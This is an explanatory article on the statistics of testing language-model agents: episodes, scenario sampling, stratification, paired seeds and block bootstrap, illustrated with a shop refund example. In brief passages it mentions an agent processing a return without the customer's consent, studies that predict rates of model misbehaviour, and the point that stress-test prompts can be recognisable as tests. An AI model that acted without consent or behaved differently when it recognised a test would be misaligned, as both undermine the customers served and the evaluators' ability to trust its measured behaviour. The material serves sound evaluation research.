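# Evaluating AI agents over multi-step episodes with sampled scenarios

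## Episodes, scenarios and what a test estimates

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions step by step in pursuit of a goal, together with the software that runs it. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. The model reads a record of what has happened so far, then writes a message or calls a tool, which is a program that looks something up or changes something. The software adds the result to the record, and the model chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers, and they test an agent by giving it tasks and scoring the outcomes.

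Much of the statistics of AI testing comes from a simpler case, in which a model answers a list of separate questions. Its answer to one question does not affect the next, so a tester can draw questions at random from a large pool and treat the score much like a survey result. An agent's actions, however, change what it sees next. If an agent looks up the wrong order, it sees that order's details and bases its later actions on them. The tester therefore cannot write down the agent's inputs in advance, but can draw at random a starting situation, along with rules for how everything around the agent behaves.

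### A refund request, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, in which a language model plays the customers the agent serves. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange two other items. The return alone is a convenient small example.

A *scenario* specifies such a test. It gives the starting state (an order database in which the bottle has the status "delivered"), the goal, any events due to happen along the way, and the rules for how the tools and the customer respond. These rules are program code for the tools and written instructions for the language model that plays the customer. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) specify tasks in nearly the same way for Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks. Each task has a starting database,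 a user's goal, a set of tools, a policy for the simulated user and hidden checks on the result. They also separate the customer's opening request from facts that the customer reveals only if the agent asks. The *environment* is everything that responds to the agent's actions, including the tools, the database and the customer.

A *run* is one execution of the agent on a scenario. In a typical run, the customer writes that they want to return an item, and the agent asks for the order number. When the customer gives it, the agent calls a lookup tool and receives the order record. The shop's policy requires the customer's consent before a return, so the agent asks for it, gets it, and calls the return tool, which changes the order's status to "return requested". The agent then tells the customer how much the refund will be.

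An *episode* is the whole sequence of observations and actions. Its *horizon* is the number of steps in it, or the limit the tester sets on that number. The *history* at a given step is everything in the episode up to that point, including material the software has since cut from the model's context, which is the text the model can read at that moment. Running the same scenario again may produce a different episode, for instance one in which the agent doesn't ask for consent.

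Other writers use different terms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a scenario a "task", a run a "trial" and an episode a "transcript". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls a single test an "instance" and uses "scenario" for a setting, such as retail, with its own tools and starting state. A group of scenarios that share a domain and tools is better called a *scenario family*.

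An *external event* is an input whose content and timing do not depend on the agent's actions. For example, the shop might send its staff a notice at 14:05 suspending refunds to gift cards, regardless of what the agent has done. A *response* is an input that does depend on the agent's earlier actions. The customer's order number is a response because the agent asked for it, and so is the record from the lookup tool.

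Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) observe in *Gaia2* that in most benchmarks the environment changes only when the agent acts, so every event is a response to the agent. Their own benchmark simulates a smartphone on which events keep arriving, some at fixed times and others timed relative to earlier events. An event timed relative to earlier ones is external only if the chain of events that triggered it includes no action by the agent. A friend's answer three minutes after the agent's message, for example, is a delayed response. Simulated time in Gaia2 also runs on while the model generates its output, so a fast agent might finish a refund before a notice scheduled for 14:05 arrives, and a slow one might not. The external event is the same for both agents, but it falls at a different point in each one's history.

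### The probability of an episode

Write $x$ for the scenario, $o_0$ for the first observation (here the customer's opening message, which the scenario fixes), $a_t$ for the agent's action at step $t$ and $o_{t+1}$ for the observation that follows it. The history when the agent chooses $a_t$ is $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The probability that a test draws scenario $x$ and then produces a particular episode of $T$ steps is

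$$P(x, o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}, o_T) = p(x) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, \rho_x(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

| Factor | Meaning | In the refund example | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p(x)$ | How often the test draws this scenario | A delivered bottle, and a customer who wants the money back | The tester |
| $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ | The chance of this action after this history | Asking for consent before the return | The agent |
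| $\rho_x(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ | The chance of this observation after this history and action | The customer's reply, or the order record | The tester, in a simulated environment, by writing the rules |

The scenario does not appear in the agent's factor because the agent cannot see the customer's hidden instructions or the whole database. They can affect its choice only through what is already in the history. External events belong in $p(x)$ because the tester sets their content and timing along with the scenario, and the observation factor only delivers them.

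To illustrate the product with invented numbers, suppose one scenario in ten is the bottle return. The agent starts by asking for the order number with probability 0.9, and the customer supplies it with probability 0.8. The agent then always looks up the order, the tool always returns the record, and the agent asks for consent with probability 0.5. An episode has this opening with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.036. If a more careful agent asks for consent with probability 0.9, the probability rises to about 0.065. The second agent will therefore meet a consenting customer far more often than the first, even though the tester has changed nothing.

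Neither half of the product gives a probability distribution over histories by itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an environment does so only in combination with a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a general treatment of agents that learn from experience, uses the same two factors for each step. The tester chooses the scenarios and, in a simulation, the rules by which the environment responds. On live websites or with human customers, the tester chooses only the scenarios.

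Yao and colleagues wrote their database tools as ordinary program functions, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result, and the observation factor is 1 for that result. The customer's reply, however, is a random draw from a language model. *CXBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark, notes that deterministic tools do not make the whole interaction deterministic. Making the agent's model always pick its most probable next word does not remove all variation either. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists floating-point rounding and hardware differences among the remaining causes.

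A tester rarely knows the numbers in the agent's factor but does not need them, because drawing a scenario and running the agent on it produces each possible episode with exactly the probability the formula gives.

### What a test estimates

A test needs an outcome, a number $f(\tau)$ that a grader computes from the episode $\tau$. In τ-bench, the outcome is 1 if the final database matches the single correct one and the agent has told the customer everything required, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an episode can pass this check and still break the rules, for example if the agent makes a return without the customer's consent. A grader that reads the whole episode could catch this violation, which a check of the final database alone would miss, so the two graders would measure different quantities on the same runs.

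Given an outcome, the quantity of interest is its average over scenarios and over the runs that each scenario can produce:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid x}[\, f(\tau)\,]\,\big].$$

The inner average is the agent's success rate on one scenario. The outer average weights these rates by how often each scenario comes up in the *target distribution*, the mix of scenarios and conditions of use that the tester wants to learn about. In a two-task example from Milletarì and Kundu, the agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task with weight 0.75 and 80% of the time on a task with weight 0.25. Its average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Equal weights would give 0.5 for the same agent, so a success rate means little unless the tester says which mix it refers to.

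The tester must also decide whether the result concerns only the scenarios in the test or the wider population they came from. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, of its guidance on AI evaluation statistics, separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the broader universe of similar questions. The same distinction applies to agents. Milletarì and Kundu explain that more runs can make the uncertainty for a fixed set of scenarios as small as the tester likes. But even if the tester knew the agent's exact success rate on every scenario in the set, its performance on the rest of the population would still be uncertain.

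A shop can estimate $\mu$ to learn how often the agent handles refunds correctly. It can use sensitivity analysis to find which features of the scenario, or which earlier steps of the episode, make that outcome vary, and by how much.

### Why independent runs are enough

Nobody can compute $\mu$ by adding up all possible episodes, because there are far too many. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, face the same difficulty with systems such as self-driving cars and start from the standard remedy, which is to run the system $N$ times and take the mean:

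$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tau_i).$$

If every run follows the episode distribution above, each outcome has expected value $\mu$, and so does their mean. If the runs are also independent, lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel, and the variance of the mean is the variance of a single outcome divided by $N$, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the typical error. These results don't require a model of how the agent works.

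Statisticians call such runs "independent and identically distributed". *Identically distributed* means that each run draws its scenario from the same distribution and uses the same agent in the same kind of environment. A tester who updates the agent's instructions halfway through the test, or replaces the model that plays the customer, averages over two different distributions. *Independent* means that, once the distribution is known, the result of one run does not help predict the result of another.

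Runs are independent only if nothing carries over from one to the next. In τ-bench, a customer can return a delivered order only once. If the first run returns the order and nobody resets the database, the second run fails because the agent can no longer change that order. Li and colleagues therefore restore the starting state of Thinkingbox before every attempt and open a separate tool session, so that no two attempts share database rows, stored tool results or side effects. An agent that keeps notes between runs would need to be reset too.

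Repeated runs of one scenario share its difficulty, so they are independent only given the scenario, and error bars have to account for that. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times per model, but the resulting 10,140 runs per model are not independent draws from a wider population of tasks. Even the 507 tasks count as independent draws only by assumption. Milletarì and Kundu state that their own framework makes this assumption, and add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

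### The whole episode as the unit of sampling

Even when runs are independent, the steps within an episode depend heavily on each other. This dependence does not distort the mean as long as each episode counts as one draw, but it becomes a problem when a tester samples the steps separately.

Suppose a tester groups the inputs from a thousand old runs by their position in the run, then builds new test histories by drawing one input at random from each group. Every input has the right frequency for its position. But suppose also that half the old runs were about the water bottle and half about a lamp, that ten inputs in each run named the product, and that no run mixed the two. A new history names the same product throughout with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. In nearly all the others, the customer asks about a bottle and then consents to the return of a lamp, or a tool confirms a return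 that the agent never requested. An agent's behaviour on such histories may show how it handles incoherent inputs, but it has no bearing on how often refunds go right.

In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) model mathematically the limits on which situations a tester can reach. They want to aim a limited number of test runs at situations that existing records cover poorly, but they cannot place the agent directly in those situations. In their model, how often a state is visited must equal the contribution from runs that start there plus the arrivals from other states, with later steps counting for less. The tester can therefore steer runs towards a neglected state only along paths that the environment allows. Using intact recorded histories avoids situations that could not occur, but those histories reflect the choices of whichever agent produced them.

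### The Markov assumption

The formula for an episode conditions every factor on the full history, which is unwieldy. Much of the theory of sequential decisions simplifies it with the *Markov assumption* that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of what comes next do not depend on anything earlier. The assumption holds for a chess position if the record of the position includes whose move it is, the castling rights and similar details, because the legal continuations then do not depend on how the players got there. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), which does not make the assumption, states a version for observations alone, in which the probabilities of the next observation would depend only on the latest observation and action.

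For a language-model agent, the environment's current condition, such as the contents of the shop's database, is an incomplete record of the state, because the right action also depends on the conversation. Two runs can have identical databases, with the bottle marked "delivered", when the customer has just consented to the return in one and the agent has not yet asked in the other. The agent should call the return tool in the first run and ask for consent in the second. The customer's replies also depend on the conversation, because the language model that plays the customer in τ-bench reads all of it before replying.

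Mistakes in the history can also make a model perform worse on later problems. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave models the same problems with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the wrong answers reduced performance by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. The study used chat questions with planted mistakes, not tool-using agents, and the size of the effect varies between models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the experimenters planted more errors in the history, but it held steady for the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. A model unaffected by its past mistakes still uses its context, so the example of the two identical databases applies to it as well.

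Including the history in the state restores the Markov property. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, defines the state as the databases together with a log of every action, observation and message. Abichandani and colleagues go further and use the history itself as the state, so each step appends an action and an observation. This is correct, but it gives up most of what made the assumption useful. Two runs seldom share a history beyond the first few steps, so a tester can rarely pool results from the same state across runs. To pause a run and continue it later, the tester must store the history as well as the database. The plain mean over independent episodes does not rely on the Markov assumption, so it needs no such change.

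## How scenarios are drawn

The success rate $\mu$ depends on $p(x)$, how often the test draws each scenario. Before drawing any scenarios, the tester has to decide which parts of a scenario may vary, where their possible values come from, and how to choose among them.

### What can vary in a scenario

The refund test has six parts that a tester can change from one scenario to the next.

| Part | Possible values in the refund test |
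|---|---|
| Starting state | The price of the bottle, the number of days since delivery |
| Goal | A refund, an exchange, an answer about the return policy |
| Persona and aims of the user | A patient customer with a valid claim, or an impatient one who wants a refund that the policy forbids |
| Tool faults | The lookup tool times out on its first call |
| Timed events | The notice suspending gift-card refunds arrives at 14:05, at 14:20 or never |
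| Rules of response | The customer accepts store credit at once, or only after refusing it twice |

A tester can write all of this as a program that makes random draws. Researchers who test self-driving cars use Scenic, a programming language made for this purpose. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that comes up behind a stationary one. The program varies the starting state by drawing the stationary car's position at random. It also varies a rule of response by drawing the distance, between 1 and 15 metres, at which the moving car changes lane.

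The simplest program draws each part of a scenario separately. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system that picks the style of a customer's request independently of the persona. The request may be direct, at three to eight words, long, with a backstory, or so vague that it leaves out what the customer wants. Separate draws can pair any persona with any style, but they can also produce an order that arrived before the customer placed it. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, describes the usual remedy, which is to draw each part's value using a model of how the parts depend on each other. The shop's program could draw the order date and then a delivery date that follows it. Timed events must also occur in a possible order.

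### Records of use, expert authors and language models

Records of use show what people ask of an agent and in what proportions, but few records can become tests. For *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 110,170 sessions of OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands, and ended with 281 tasks. They had to rebuild the files each user had been working on and write a program to check each result, so they tended to lose tasks that depended on private services, passwords or taste. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' requests, avoids this loss because it doesn't rebuild files or use checking programs. This preserves the mix of requests, but the scores depend entirely on judges.

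Filtering can also change how hard the tasks are. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) collected about 20,000 sessions with coding agents and identified 14,603 as requests about code. They chose 300 in which labels such as task type and user role had nearly the same frequencies as in the whole set, then screened these down to 129. The screening excluded trivial edits and favoured tasks likely to separate strong agents from weak ones. The remaining tasks may therefore have the same mix of labels as real traffic but be harder than real tasks with the same labels.

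Records also reflect the people who already use the agent. Lv and colleagues used only sessions from employees of one organisation. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) draws its 852 tasks from an AI startup, where the largest groups are product, project, engineering and IT staff. Neither set can show what hospital administrators would ask for.

Expert authors can write situations that no log contains, such as a customer whose claim falls under two conflicting rules, and can work out the right answer in advance. They tend to miss work that is hard to specify or check. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto US occupations. Most tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although most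 of the work in both fields is digital. They suggest that benchmark makers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. Experts did not write all of these benchmarks, so they are not solely responsible for the imbalance. SWE-bench, for instance, takes its problems from public software projects. Shi and colleagues found that bug fixing makes up 67.4% of three of its test sets but only 13.8% of the coding requests they could classify by task type.

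WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks curated by human experts, is a more direct example. Lv and colleagues sorted its tasks into the categories they used for OpenClaw and found no overlap with what OpenClaw's users had asked for. They add that WebArena may still be realistic for some other group of users.

A language model can generate almost any number of scenarios. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes 3,000 generated tasks for the same websites as WebArena, 500 for each site, and notes that some are simpler than the experts' tasks. The equal split is a design choice and does not measure how often people use each site. Another common fault is too much detail. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) found that generated tasks often spelled out the whole procedure (check the logs, verify the database, roll back the update), so an agent's runs all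 looked alike. To fix this, a model rewrote each request as a short complaint, and the simulated user revealed the decisive details only when asked.

For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators reviewed 160 of the 960 scenarios that a model had expanded and found problems in 13, most often an unclear role or the wrong risk label. Such a review cannot reveal scenarios that the model failed to generate. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) uses a second model to reject near-duplicates and select the candidate that adds the most variety. This widens the range of topics, but evaluators still need records of use to set how often each topic appears.

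### Three ways to draw a sample

Suppose that 90% of the shop's requests are routine and the agent handles 95% of them correctly. The other 10% involve a conflict, such as a customer who demands a refund the policy forbids, and here it succeeds 60% of the time. Its true success rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.915.$$

The shop does not know these success rates and can afford 200 runs, each on a different scenario.

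*Simple random sampling* draws each scenario independently, with a probability equal to its share of use, and takes the plain mean of the outcomes. A test of 200 runs will usually contain between 12 and 28 conflicts, varying by chance, and a test with many conflicts will make the agent look worse than it is.

*Stratified sampling* removes this source of luck. The tester divides the scenarios into groups, called strata, fixes the number of runs for each, and draws at random within each one. If stratum $h$ has share $W_h$ of use, $n_h$ runs, an observed success rate $\bar{y}_h$ and a variance of $\sigma_h^2$ between single outcomes, the estimate and its variance are

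$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_h W_h \bar{y}_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 \sigma_h^2}{n_h}.$$

The formula weights each group by its share of use, regardless of its share of the test. A tester who runs 100 scenarios of each kind and takes the plain mean will get about 77.5%, which is 14 points too low. Weighting the two observed rates by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an expected result of 91.5%. Lv and colleagues define this kind of score for RealClawBench, with weights taken from the OpenClaw logs, but their main ranking uses the plain mean.

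The table compares the typical error, or standard error, of several designs, in percentage points.

| Design | Routine runs | Conflict runs | Error in overall rate | Error in conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 180 | About 20 | 2.0 | About 11 |
| Stratified by share of use | 180 | 20 | 1.8 | 11.0 |
| Stratified for the best overall rate | 160 | 40 | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| Equal numbers, reweighted | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

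Stratifying by share of use helps only modestly here because most of the variation lies within the two groups. The best split for estimating the overall rate gives each group runs in proportion to $W_h\sigma_h$, where $W_h$ is the group's share of use and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its outcomes. Conflicts therefore get more runs than their share of use, since their outcomes are less predictable. Giving both groups equal numbers of runs loses this small gain but yields a far better estimate of how the agent handles conflicts.

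Reweighting gives an accurate estimate only if the shares are accurate. If conflicts actually make up 20% of requests, the true rate is 88%, and an estimate of 91.5% is off by more than the typical sampling error of any of these designs. Shares taken from logs can also be unreliable. For example, Shi and colleagues could assign a task type to only 7,590 of their 14,603 coding sessions. Reweighting also can't correct a bias within a stratum. If the tester had to drop every conflict that involved a private payment service, weighting the remaining conflicts correctly will not show how the agent handles the missing ones.

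*Latin hypercube sampling* suits scenarios with several numerical parameters, such as the price of the item, the days since delivery and the time of the notice. To draw $n$ scenarios, the tester divides each parameter's range into $n$ intervals of equal probability and draws one value from each interval. The tester then shuffles each parameter's values separately and builds the first scenario from the first value in each list, the second from the second values, and so on. With four scenarios, the prices might come from quarters 3, 1, 4 and 2 of their range and the delivery times from quarters 2, 4, 1 and 3. The four scenarios cover each quarter of every range exactly once, whereas a full grid over three parameters would take 64 scenarios.

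Latin hypercube sampling removes nearly all of the error that comes from the choice of parameter values if each parameter raises or lowers the success rate by an amount that does not depend on the others. It helps much less if the agent fails only on a combination, such as an expensive item returned late, and it does not reduce the error from the agent's own randomness. With $n$ scenarios, its variance is at most $n/(n-1)$ times that of simple random sampling, a negligible increase when $n$ is 100. The usual formula for the error does not apply because the scenarios are not independent, but a tester can estimate the error by drawing several separate Latin hypercubes and comparing their means. The method also assumes that the parameters are unrelated in use.

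All three methods spread scenarios evenly only over the conditions the tester sets at the start. Suppose 100 scenarios cover prices and delivery times evenly, but the agent hands 95 of the customers to a human colleague right after looking up the order. Only five episodes reach the return tool, so the tester learns little about how the agent uses it. Another agent might reach the return tool in 90 of the same 100 scenarios. A tester who cares about a particular step therefore has to count how many episodes reached it.

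### Frequency of use or coverage of hard conditions

A shop that wants to know what share of next month's requests the agent will handle correctly should sample requests in proportion to how often they occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared this approach with testing on hard prompts, which had provoked misbehaviour before. For the representative sample, they drew recent ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random, had a new model write the next reply in each, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. Among kinds whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the representative sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 13.

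These numbers are small, and the study tested single replies, whereas an agent test would need whole episodes. The representative sample was also less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change, and one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common in use as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less to the sample of conversations.

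The argument for coverage is that some rare conditions matter. If a certain conflict between rules occurs in one request in a thousand, a test of 200 requests drawn by frequency has an 82% chance of missing it, but a shop with 100,000 requests a month would still encounter it about 100 times. To find out whether the agent copes with that conflict, a tester has to include it deliberately. Williams and colleagues regard stress tests as crucial for rare, severe risks. However, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that prompts written for such tests can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

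A stratified test gives a success rate for each stratum, which shows where the agent struggles. If the tester knows each stratum's share of use, the mean of these rates, weighted by share, estimates how the agent will do overall. Lv and colleagues sampled common categories roughly by frequency and guaranteed rare ones a minimum number of tasks. Stratifying works for difficult conditions that the tester can name in advance, but finding unknown ones requires a search for failures.

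### Comparing two agents on the same scenarios and seeds

To compare two agents, a tester could draw a separate set of scenarios for each, but one agent might then get an easier set. Running both on the same scenarios removes this difference. The tester can also reuse the random *seed*, a number that determines the whole sequence produced by a random-number generator, so that both agents meet the same tool faults and the same choices by the customer. If $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two agents' outcomes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes on the same scenario and seed, the difference between their means over $n$ pairs has variance

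$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}.$$

Suppose that agent A succeeds on 183 of 200 scenarios and agent B on 173, a difference of five points. If each agent ran on a separate set of scenarios, the standard error of this difference would be 3.1 points, so the difference could easily be luck. Now suppose both agents ran on the same 200 scenarios, and both failed on 14, A alone on 3, and B alone on 13. The 14 shared failures cancel out, the correlation between the agents' results is about 0.6, and the standard error falls to 2.0 points. These 400 runs give the same precision as about 1,000 runs on separate sets.

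Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured this effect in a simulated economy where a learning algorithm set taxes with or without a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and on what the algorithm was trained to achieve. In one comparison, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 under pairing. When Sharma treated the same 44 runs as independent, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Pairing gains nothing if the correlation is zero and makes the comparison noisier if it is negative.

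*Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), a study of factory and call-centre simulations, repeats a textbook warning that a tester can measure the gain from shared random numbers only by repeating the runs without them. This seems too strict for a simple difference of means, because the paired results already provide estimates of both variances and the correlation.

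A shared seed can stop giving the two agents the same random events as soon as they act differently. Suppose the environment takes its random numbers from a single list. The first number determines whether the lookup tool times out, and in agent A's run the second determines whether the customer accepts store credit. Agent B searches the return policy before offering credit, and this search uses the second number. The third number then determines the response of B's customer, who may refuse where A's customer accepted. Every later random choice in B's run may also differ from its counterpart in A's, even where the extra search should have made no difference.

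Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) solve this problem for disease models in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. They give each kind of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected, its own random number generator, seeded from the shared seed and the decision's name. The program resets each generator to a known position at every time step and gives each simulated person a fixed place in the list of numbers it produces. Adding a decision to one simulation then doesn't change the random numbers used for the other decisions.

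In the refund test, the tester could compute each random number from the seed, the scenario and a name such as "lookup tool, first call" or "customer's answer to store credit". Agent B's search would then use its own number, and both customers would give the same answer to the same offer. Matching the answers is harder when a language model plays the customer, since a different conversation can lead to different words even with the same random numbers. The tester can partly solve this by drawing the customer's decisions in advance and leaving only the wording to the model.

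Naming the random numbers removes accidental differences, but not those caused by different actions. Klein and colleagues simulated the effect of continuing a circumcision programme that reduces HIV infections. Compared with a single shared list, their method cut the number of simulations needed to estimate infections averted to a given precision by a factor of 24 after 5 years. That factor fell to 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50, as the programme's effects spread through the population. The method also helped more with small changes than with large ones. In a model of deaths from bleeding after childbirth, the reduction was 38-fold when treatment reached 10% of mothers and 3-fold when it reached 90%. Disease models are very different from language-model agents, but the same reasoning suggests that pairing will help most when a tester compares two similar versions of an agent over short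 episodes. Over longer episodes, different actions, such as issuing or refusing a refund, lead to different conversations with the customer.

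## Keeping the time order of events in sampled scenarios

Many external events come in series, such as a town's hourly demand for electricity, the messages reaching an inbox over a day, or the minutes during which a payment service is down. A tester can easily make new series by rearranging old ones, but doing so carelessly produces sequences that could never occur. Sampled events must preserve the dependence between successive values, the order of causes and effects, and the limits on what anyone could know at each moment.

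### How shuffling hides extreme days

Suppose an agent buys electricity a day ahead for a town. Each scenario includes the town's 24 hourly loads, which are external events because demand does not depend on what the agent buys. The tester builds each new day by taking each hour's load from a different past day, chosen at random. Each hour then has a realistic load, and the average daily total is correct, but the new days lack the long stretches of high demand that occur on real hot days.

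To see how much this matters, let every hourly load have standard deviation $\sigma$. Let neighbouring hours correlate at 0.8, and let the correlation fall geometrically with distance, so that hours $k$ apart correlate at $0.8^k$. The variance of the daily total is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of hours, including each hour with itself. There are $24-k$ pairs of hours at distance $k$, and each pair counts twice:

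$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{real total}) = \sigma^2\Big[24 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{23}(24-k)\,0.8^k\Big] = \sigma^2\,(24 + 2 \times 76.1) = 176.2\,\sigma^2.$$

In the new days the hours are independent, so the variance of the daily total is the sum of the 24 hourly variances, $24\sigma^2$. The standard deviation of the daily total is therefore $13.3\sigma$ in reality but $4.9\sigma$ in the test, too small by a factor of $\sqrt{176.2/24} \approx 2.7$.

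If daily totals follow a normal distribution, the town exceeds its average by more than two standard deviations on about eight days a year. In the shuffled scenarios, a total that high would occur about once in 30 million days, so the test would never show whether the agent had bought enough for such a day. The error comes from mixing hours from different days. Shuffling the hours within one day would leave its total unchanged, but it might move the evening peak to four in the morning.

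Bühlmann's *Bootstraps for Time Series* (2002), a review of resampling methods, uses the same sum of covariances to explain why the uncertainty of an average is harder to estimate from a time series than from independent data.

### Resampling runs of consecutive observations

A bootstrap makes new data sets by drawing observations at random, with replacement, from an existing one. The *block bootstrap* draws runs of consecutive observations, called blocks. *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024) gives a simple method. The tester cuts a series of $n$ values into overlapping blocks of length $\ell$ (values 1 to $\ell$, values 2 to $\ell+1$, and so on), draws $n/\ell$ blocks with replacement, and puts them end to end in the order drawn. Because the blocks are drawn independently, the new series keeps the dependence between values only within each block. Values near the ends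 of the original series belong to fewer blocks than the rest, so a circular version treats that series as a loop.

The table shows how much of the variation in the town's daily total load remains if every new day starts with a new block and each block comes from a different day.

| Hours per block | Standard deviation of the daily total | Share of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9σ | 37% |
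| 3 | 7.7σ | 58% |
| 6 | 9.9σ | 75% |
| 12 | 11.9σ | 90% |
| 24 | 13.3σ | 100% |

Whole-day blocks get the daily total right but still break the link between one evening and the next morning, so the standard deviation of a weekly total would be about 8% too small.

Longer blocks keep more of the dependence, but they leave fewer distinct blocks to draw from. Carlstein, Do and colleagues (1998), in *Matched-block bootstrap for dependent data*, describe this trade-off for someone who wants to know how much the mean of a series varies. The squared bias of the bootstrap's answer shrinks in proportion to $1/(n\ell)^2$, while its variance grows in proportion to $\ell/n^3$. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives a best length of

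$$\ell = C\,n^{1/3}.$$

If the record is eight times as long, the blocks therefore need to be only twice as long. The constant $C$ depends on how strongly the values depend on each other. For loads with the correlations above and non-overlapping blocks, $C$ is about 2.7, which gives a block length of 56 hours for a year of hourly records.

With real data the tester does not know $C$. Carlstein and colleagues suggest trying several lengths on shorter stretches of the record, comparing each result with the variation between stretches, and then scaling up the best length. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) uses a cube-root rule with a multiplier of 4, which worked well in its experiments. The best length also depends on the purpose. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), it grows with $n^{1/3}$ for estimating a variance but with $n^{1/4}$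 or $n^{1/5}$ for estimating probabilities, and the results can be sensitive to the choice of length.

All these rules minimise the error of an estimate, which differs from making one series realistic enough to test an agent. For an episode that lasts a day, a whole recorded day is the safest block, but a tester with 60 recorded days can then show the agent only those 60. Shorter blocks give more combinations but introduce breaks within the day.

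The block bootstrap also assumes that the series is *stationary*, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Electricity demand is not stationary, because it varies with the time of day and the season. The bootstrap could therefore place a block from a July afternoon in a January night. The tester can reduce this problem by filling each position only with blocks from the same hours and season, as in the table above, where each block keeps its place in the day.

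### Related series and the joins between blocks

An agent often sees several series that move together. On a busy day at the shop, the lookup tool times out more often, and customers wait longer and write angrier messages. If the tester draws the time-outs from one day and the messages from another, customers complain about delays that never happened. The tester can avoid this by treating everything recorded at one moment as a single observation with several parts. *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2008) defines the block bootstrap this way, so each block contains all the series for the same stretch of time.

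Joint blocks keep the series aligned with each other but don't remove the breaks between one block and the next. Bühlmann gives an example with a series of 512 values, in which a very low value never comes immediately before a very high one, or the reverse. After resampling in 64 blocks of eight values, such pairs appear at the joins. They can strongly affect any statistic computed from neighbouring values, such as the correlation between them. Bühlmann therefore forms the pairs first and then resamples blocks of pairs, so that every pair in the calculation comes from the original series. This works for computing a statistic, but an agent has to see one continuous series, which will still contain the joins.

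Carlstein and colleagues instead favour blocks that continue from a point similar to where the current block ended. Suppose the current block ends at a load of 900 megawatts. The program looks up the value that came just before each candidate block in the original record, and is more likely to pick a block if that value was close to 900. In theory, if the next value depends only on the current one (the Markov assumption), this reduces the bias in the estimated variance by an order of magnitude. Otherwise the reduction is smaller. Matching on several past values quickly becomes impractical, because hardly any blocks match on all of them.

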